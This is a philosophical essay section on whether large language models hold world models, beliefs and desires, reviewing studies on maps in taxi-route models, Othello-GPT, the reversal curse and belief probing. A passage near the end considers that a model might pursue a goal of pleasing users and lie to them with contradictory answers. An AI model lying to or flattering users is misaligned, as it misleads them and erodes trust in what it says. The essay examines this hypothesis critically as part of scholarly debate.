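Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since looked inside these models and found that the random-route model does contain an accurate map. They could reliably read off the model's current location for 99.6% of junctions. When they changed the location in its activations to a junction next to the destination, the model usually chose the turn that would be right from there. The model made mistakes because it lost track of its location on the map. It represents thousands of junctions in overlapping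 ways, and on long, unfamiliar journeys it can confuse one with another. When they strengthened the signal for the correct junction, the share of journeys with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong to infer from this model's bad directions that it had a bad map. Their conclusion is better supported for the other two models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off only 13% and 17% of the junctions from these models, although both kept track of the destination's direction.

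The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on Vafa and colleagues' tests, while a version trained on championship games did badly. But even the successful version may choose its moves by narrow rules, each covering a particular pattern of discs. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour "less psychological" than if it used a few general principles. The model could still represent the board, since the rules need something to apply to, and people also recognise familiar patterns when they play board games. But the finding weakens the comparison with someone who understands the rules of the game and works out what they allow.

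Another failure is that models could recall some facts in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent 33% of the time. For a cleaner test, they trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed an imaginary piece. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When it was given the name and asked for the description, its accuracy was close to zero.

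The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the reversal curse, which looks like a failure of very basic reasoning, lies in how training stores facts in the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein's main claim is about activations. The failure also depends on the training method. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model with a different training objective reached about 80% on a task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training models on reversed text. Neither the original results nor the logic puzzles that GPT-4o failed show that current models fail in the same way.

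### What should we conclude from failures?

Goldstein and Levinstein answer that the representations may still be there, but complex and dependent on context. A model might represent something well in one setting and fail to use the representation in another, as the random-route taxi model seems to do. But this answer could be used to excuse any failure. Beckmann and colleagues show how to test it, by looking for the representation and checking whether strengthening it reduces the errors. The shortest-route models show that sometimes a model has no good representation.

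In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view with a different argument. They use "robustness strategy" to mean arguing that a model lacks an ability because it fails on some versions of a task. Similarly, a teacher might doubt that a student understands arithmetic if the student does well only on that teacher's tests. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this reasoning but say that we must first rule out other explanations for the failures. For example, models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few chunks rather than as separate letters.

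People make odd mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Models made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says the injured boy is "my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models gave that answer even when the riddle said the mother had died in the crash.

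The comparison shows that a few failures can't prove that a system never reasons. It gives less support to the claim that models do reason, because we have plenty of other evidence that people reason, while the two sides dispute the corresponding evidence about models. Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that we have no agreed standard for how closely a system's mistakes must match ours. A demanding account of belief might require a believer to feel discomfort when evidence goes against a belief, while a very permissive one might count a chess computer as a believer.

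### What does training select for?

Teleosemantics, developed by Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others, holds that a state represents something only if it has the function of tracking that thing. In living things, functions usually come from natural selection. In Neander's example, toads have states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Toads with these states caught more flies, so natural selection preserved the states. On this view, the states therefore represent such objects.

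Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training plays the same role for an LLM as natural selection does for an organism. Training keeps changes to the weights that reduce prediction errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism reproduce. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights in a direction that lowers error, but they think this difference is unimportant because both processes set a standard for what counts as working properly.

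A larger difference is that evolution selects among many reproducing organisms, while training repeatedly adjusts a single model. A theory that ties functions to reproduction may therefore exclude LLMs. Training is more like an animal's learning from feedback, and Dretske allows that learning can determine what a state represents.

Critics argue that LLMs fail this condition because they are "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues. On this view, training rewards a model only for predicting words, so its states don't have the function of representing anything else. Goldstein and Levinstein give four replies.

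Goldstein and Levinstein first reply that the argument from pattern matching would also count against human thinking, which relies heavily on recognising patterns. They could strengthen this reply with their own comparison to evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction and doesn't directly select for truth, but it still produced brains that represent the world.

Goldstein and Levinstein also point to abilities that developers didn't explicitly train for, such as learning a new task from a few examples in a prompt. This reply fits badly with teleosemantics, because if an ability is only a side effect of training, training did not select for it and it has no function in the required sense. Their appeal to the internal representations that researchers have found has a similar weakness. A teleosemantic sceptic can accept that these states are rich and well organised and still ask whether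 they have the right function.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a means to predicting text. A model will be better at continuing a physics textbook if it has some grasp of physics. If so, training selects for that grasp because it reduces errors, just as evolution selected for good eyesight because it helped animals survive.

The taxi results suggest that a model develops a world model only when its training data make one useful. Shortest routes cover a narrow range of journeys, and models trained on them predicted legal turns almost perfectly without a good map. Random routes cover many more situations, and the model trained on them developed an accurate map. That model also had far more training data, so variety may not fully explain the difference. But the two Othello models fit the same pattern, since the one trained on random games represented the board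 much better than the one trained on championship games.

### The world or text about the world?

Even a model that needs information about Dallas to answer a question might only be tracking what people write about Dallas. If nearly all its training text had put Dallas in Ohio, pretraining would have rewarded the model for answering "Columbus" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

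Goldstein and Levinstein could answer, as they do about cats, that the world shapes what people write, so a state that tracks Dallas helps to predict the text. Whether this is enough depends on a dispute within teleosemantics. Some philosophers say that the toad's state represents food rather than the small, dark objects that trigger it, because catching food helped toads survive. By the same reasoning, they can say that the model represents Dallas, while someone who agrees with Neander about the toad has more reason to say that it represents patterns in text.

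Later training may help a model do more than repeat its training text. If developers reward a model for writing code that works or getting sums right, they select for correct answers and not just for answers that sound like that text. Ratings from people do this less reliably, because people can prefer a false answer.

Grzankowski and colleagues call arguments from a model's origins or basic workings the "etiological strategy", and they distinguish two versions. One is that we don't need to mention reasoning because next-word prediction already explains what the model does. They reply that both explanations can be true, just as we can explain a person's action by her neurons and also by her beliefs. When a model completes "All men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is", it predicts a word, but the task is also a small exercise in logic. The word-prediction explanation also fits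 any output, so it doesn't help us much to predict what the model will do next.

The other version is that models have the wrong kind of history to understand anything. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that sceptics rarely show either that understanding requires a particular kind of history or that models lack it. This is a fair criticism of sceptics who assume the requirement, but defenders of teleosemantics give reasons for it. Goldstein and Levinstein still need to show that training gives a model's states the function of tracking the world if they are to answer those defenders.

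Grzankowski and colleagues defend "modest inflationism", the view that we may sometimes credit LLMs with beliefs in a minimal sense. To have such a belief, an LLM would need only an internal state with the right content and the right effects on its behavior. They offer this as a working hypothesis and accept that human belief may involve much more.

### How far does the evidence reach?

Even a Roomba may partly meet some of Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions for representation. When it bumps into a wall, its sensor carries information about the wall and makes it turn. They argue that LLMs meet the conditions to a higher degree, and they are surely right. But a system can do much better than a Roomba and still fall well short of a person. They do not say how fully a system must meet the conditions to have representations, and they allow that there may be no definite answer.

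The evidence also comes from systems very different from ChatGPT. Nanda's network only adds numbers, Othello-GPT receives only moves, and the taxi models receive only directions. Goldstein and Levinstein call the first two LLMs, but none of them is a language model in the ordinary sense. The evidence from these systems is the most complete, because researchers know exactly what each small "world" contains and can check a model's whole map or board against it.

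The evidence is more scattered for models that handle ordinary language. The experiments on colours and directions used GPT-3, the maps of real places came from Llama-2, and the best evidence of reasoning in steps comes from selected prompts given to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is reasonable to expect a model that can do one of these things to do some of the others. But this inference from one system to another is uncertain, because the taxi models show that two networks of the same design can differ greatly in how well they represent the same streets.

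## Do language models have beliefs and desires that explain what they do?

A system can represent the world without having beliefs, because beliefs also guide action. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker therefore defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

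Suppose a woman turns left at a junction. She may believe that the bakery is on the left and want to reach it, or believe that it is on the right and want to avoid the baker. We can infer her beliefs from her behaviour only if we assume something about her desires, and vice versa. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that a model could meet their conditions for representation and still lack beliefs and desires, because its behaviour might be too disorganised.

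### What the two theories require

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best-known interpretationists. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett's view that anything whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". For an interpretationist, what happens inside the model doesn't directly matter.

Critics often complain that interpretationists mistake a useful way of talking for the truth. Goldstein and the philosopher Harvey Lederman defend interpretationism about chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), and Goldstein answers the complaint in a comment on the blog pauldfr. He compares them to tectonic plates, whose existence depends on whether our best geological theory includes them, and points out that nobody calls plates "as if" objects. In the same way, he argues, beliefs and desires exist if they are part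 of the best theory of behaviour.

Chalmers avoids this dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by describing LLMs as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that Chalmers defines a quasi-belief the way interpretationists define a belief. But Chalmers offers this only as the definition of a new word, not as a theory of belief. To use Congdon's example, we can then say that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare without deciding whether it really believes in anything. More behavioural evidence won't settle who is right about the word "belief", since Goldstein and Chalmers can agree on every prediction.

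Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that to believe it is raining, a system must have an internal state that represents rain and plays the right causal role, for example by combining with a desire to stay dry. If a machine behaved exactly like a person but worked by looking up every response in an enormous table, an interpretationist might have to count it as a believer, but a representationalist would not.

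Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question easier to settle, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, while evidence about its behaviour is limited. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* disputes this, arguing that tools for inspecting models can't identify beliefs, desires or intentions without behavioural evidence. Stalnaker's definitions suggest the same, because we can't tell whether a state plays the role of a belief without knowing something about what the system does.

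### Does a chatbot act?

Goldstein and Levinstein give two replies to the worry that an LLM can't act because, on its own, it only produces text. The first is that some models already control robots. Google's PaLM-E, for example, can pick out a bag of crisps from a counter when a user asks for it in writing. The second is that producing text is enough to count as acting. If a person could act only by writing, we wouldn't doubt that she had beliefs and desires, and people already use text to move money, end friendships and run companies.

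Goldstein and Levinstein take their example of planning in text from a study of economic games by Mei and colleagues (2024). In the Ultimatum Game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, rejects the split, neither gets anything. After playing the responder, the older of two ChatGPT models tended to make higher offers as the proposer, while GPT-4's offers stayed the same. GPT-4 asked for less as the responder if it had already been the proposer.

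Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that LLMs can use game theory to deal with other agents. A person might well make a fairer offer after playing the other role. But a system whose output shifts with the preceding text would also behave differently after switching roles. The games are therefore only weak evidence of the stable goals that the theory requires.

Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code across many files, and try something else when a plan fails. An interpretationist can say that such an agent believes that a certain file contains the bug, wants to meet the user's specification and intends to rewrite the file. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has found that leading models can complete some tasks that take skilled people hours. It is hard to explain how a system could complete such tasks without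 mentioning what it is trying to achieve.

### Three doubts about agents

One of Goldstein and Levinstein's three reservations about these agents is that users set the agents' goals. The philosopher Tom Cochrane makes this his main argument in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). He accepts that agents develop complex and unexpected sub-goals, but argues that these mean nothing apart from the aims humans give the agents. Similarly, a footballer's attempt to run past a defender makes sense only because she is trying to score. Cochrane thinks real agents pursue goals because they care about things, and that this caring grows out of the processes by which living bodies keep themselves alive.

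Where a goal came from shouldn't matter much to an interpretationist. An employee who works hard on a project wants it to succeed, even if her manager chose it. Cochrane can reply that she has deeper desires of her own, such as keeping her job, and that an AI agent has nothing similar. That difference better supports the claim that the agent's desires are shallow or borrowed than the claim that the agent has none. To reach the stronger conclusion, Cochrane needs his premise that only living things can have goals of their own, which many theories of desire reject.

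Goldstein and Levinstein's second reservation is that agents start each session without memory, but this no longer applies to every product. ChatGPT can carry saved details from one conversation to another, and coding agents can keep notes in files that they read in later sessions. These notes leave the model's weights unchanged, so they work more like a diary than ordinary memory. But a person with severe amnesia who relied on a diary would still have beliefs and desires. A lack of memory limits how long an agent's beliefs last, but doesn't show that it never had them.

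The third reservation is the most serious. Raphaël Millière (2025) argues that the usual methods for training models to behave well produce only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt, and no real deliberation. Pretraining, fine-tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request all shape what an agent does, with no clear order of priority among them. An agent might therefore have competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. People have conflicting motives too, but we can often say which ones matter more to them. We would need to know whether an agent also resolves such conflicts consistently.

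### The problem of instability

Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023) point out that small changes in a question's wording can make an LLM behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein call this potentially the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires. Someone who wants to get to the airport will take a taxi if the train is cancelled. We attribute the desire to her because her actions change with the circumstances while the outcome they promote stays the same. If a model's actions promote one outcome when a question ends with "please" and another when it doesn't, there is no single outcome we could call its goal.

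Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent. On this view, an agent playing chess with you wants to win but has no interest in poetry. Goldstein develops this idea in his comment on pauldfr's blog, where he says it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs and desires that belongs to the whole model. Chalmers similarly identifies the quasi-agents we talk to with virtual entities, each tied to the memory of a particular conversation.

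This reply deals well with differences between tasks but less well with small changes in wording, because it implies that two people who ask almost the same question may be talking to agents with different desires. If a conversation consists of one question and one answer, we can always invent a desire to fit the answer, and we have no further behaviour to test it against. In a long coding session, we can attribute a goal early on and see whether it predicts what the agent does when its first plan fails. The reply therefore works best for long conversations in which the agent's behaviour is consistent.

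If each conversation is its own agent, then letting Claude end conversations that seem to distress it, as Anthropic did in August 2025, may not be a kindness. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) argue in *Claude's Right to Die?* that ending a chat could be akin to unintended suicide. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) offers a way to avoid that consequence. On this view, the model generates fictional characters, and we can predict what it will write by thinking about a character's beliefs and desires, as we can with a character in a novel. The chess player's desire to win would then be fictional, like Hamlet's desire for revenge.

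Goldstein and Levinstein also reply that the instability might be only apparent. A model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying different things to different people. Contradictory answers would then be evidence that the model is lying, not that it lacks beliefs.

The hypothesis that a model wants to please its user risks explaining any behaviour. Even when the model disagrees with her, we could say it is trying to please her by seeming honest. The hypothesis is useful only if it rules something out. For example, it predicts that a model's answers will shift when a user reveals her opinion, but not when we change details that no user would care about. If trivial changes in wording still alter the answers, a desire to please doesn't explain why. To claim that the model is lying, we also need a way to find out what it believes apart from what it says.

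Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing whether a model's strategies in games persist when the prompt changes. Two researchers have since run a similar test of models' beliefs.

### One number behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from Goldstein and Lederman's version of interpretationism, on which the test is how well we can predict a system's actions by assuming it is rational. Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

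They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

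For each case, they asked for 16 responses. Three were judgements of likelihood: a numerical probability, a choice between five ranges of probability, and a choice on a scale such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One simply asked what to do, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 consisted of four sets of three instructions that should lead to the same choice. For example, a model should make the same decision in each of these situations:

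- It should screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- It can take a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.
- Missing a case of the disease is four times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, about each case. For each type of decision, they modelled the probability of a "yes" as

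logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The number β, which must be positive, measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief, while α and β together determine the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The odds of a "yes" are therefore e^α × (z/(1 − z))^β. Suppose e^α is 16 and β is 2. If z is 0.2, its odds are 1/4, so the odds of a "yes" are 16 × 1/16 = 1, which is a probability of 50%. The probability of a "yes" is 94% if z is 0.5 and 16% if z is 0.1.

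These restrictions are essential because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a single number could encode any behaviour if the rule connecting it to the answers were flexible enough. Under their rule, a stronger belief must always make a "yes" more likely. The idea that a model just wants to please its users has no such restriction unless someone adds one.

They estimated α and β from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from a model's three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements. They measured how often the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or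 a more flexible curve made almost no difference.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule to decisions made under two kinds of instruction, such as probability thresholds and costs, and used it to predict decisions under the third, such as bets. They also fitted it in two domains and tested it in the third. For the most capable models, the predictions remained very accurate even when both the kind of instruction and the domain were new. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described another way, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

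These results weaken the instability objection as it applies to beliefs. The objection dates from 2023, and at least some changes in wording that used to alter models' answers no longer alter those of the best models. But Smolin and Wilder tested only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. They did not test whether a model's beliefs survive pressure from a user or an instruction to play a different character.

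They also studied to what extent beliefs belong to a model or to a particular conversation. They had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had followed. Answers after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers after another, although less well. Beliefs can therefore differ between conversations with the same model, but the conversations also have much in common, which makes it less natural to treat them as completely separate agents.

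The study gives much better evidence for beliefs than for desires. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the instructions stated the threshold, payoffs or costs, so the model didn't need preferences of its own. Even the open question about Werewolf had an obvious aim, because the model saw the game from the side of a player who wants to find the werewolves. A program that estimates probabilities and applies whatever rule it is given would do very well on this test. To find evidence of desires, researchers would have to leave the aims open and see whether one set of preferences predicts a model's choices across many situations.

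### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A representationalist will ask whether an internal state plays the role of the number z. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for such a state, which a model can meet to varying degrees.

**Accuracy** requires the state to be right about most things we would expect the model to know, but this is not enough on its own. One set of probes seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true, with an accuracy above 80% on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%. The probes had evidently found something that merely correlated with truth in the original examples.

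**Coherence** requires the beliefs to fit together. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. But a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be coherent too. **Uniformity** requires the same way of reading beliefs to work for every subject, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against this, since models seem to encode truth differently even for positive and negative statements about cities. **Use** requires the model to rely on the state to produce its text. If we change its belief that umbrellas keep people dry, it should stop recommending an umbrella to someone going out in the rain.

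A newer study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence about use. (This is Ariel Goldstein, not Simon.) The researchers gave two models questions along with a suggested false answer. For example, a prompt might say that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York, and then ask for the capital of France. While the model reasoned, the researchers copied its internal states into a separate run of the same model and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Paris or New York. They treated the answer that appeared more often as the dominant belief.

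The dominant belief usually matched the model's final answer. The researchers then strengthened the state for the answer the model hadn't chosen. This shifted the model's preference between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7–85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the answer, compared with 50% by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the model still gave its original answer, so these figures don't show how often the model's answer changed.

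This is moderate evidence that models use these states, but it is less clear that the states are beliefs. Strengthening "New York" might make the words "New York" more likely without making the model more inclined to think that New York is the capital of France. The researchers addressed a similar worry about the prompts, and found that mentioning the false answer in a neutral sentence affected the internal states much less than asserting it did.

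The study provides less evidence on the other standards. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief by its role, not its truth, so they didn't set out to test accuracy. They also didn't check whether strengthening one belief changed others that should follow from it, as coherence requires. Their method worked on both factual questions and sentences with ambiguous pronouns, which is limited evidence of uniformity, but the signal was weaker for the pronouns. The evidence for belief from the best models' behavior is therefore currently stronger than the evidence from their internal workings, which is the opposite of what Goldstein and Levinstein expected.

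### Can a model change its mind?

The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a state is a belief only if its owner can revise it. If you believe something, you ought to give it up when you get strong evidence against it, and you can't be obliged to do what you are unable to do. This seems to count against LLMs having beliefs, because their weights normally stay fixed once training ends.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn within a conversation. If a user gives GPT-3 the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then asks about Marie Curie, it can work out from the examples that the user wants her nationality. A model can also accept a correction and rely on it for the rest of the conversation. It usually forgets the correction by the next conversation, but people forget things too.

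The study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues supports this reply, but also shows how badly models can revise their beliefs. Attributing a false answer to an encyclopedia moved the models' internal states further towards that answer than attributing it to an anonymous Reddit post, as it should. But in one of the two models, Google's Gemma 3, even the Reddit post typically made the false answer dominant. People also believe claims from unreliable sources, and Helton's argument requires only that a believer be able to respond to evidence.

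The reply works only for the temporary beliefs in a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that, by Helton's standard, the lasting information in the weights might not count as belief, even though it guides what the model says. A chatbot that saves corrections and reads them in later conversations could come closer to meeting the standard, since a user could permanently change what it says about a subject.
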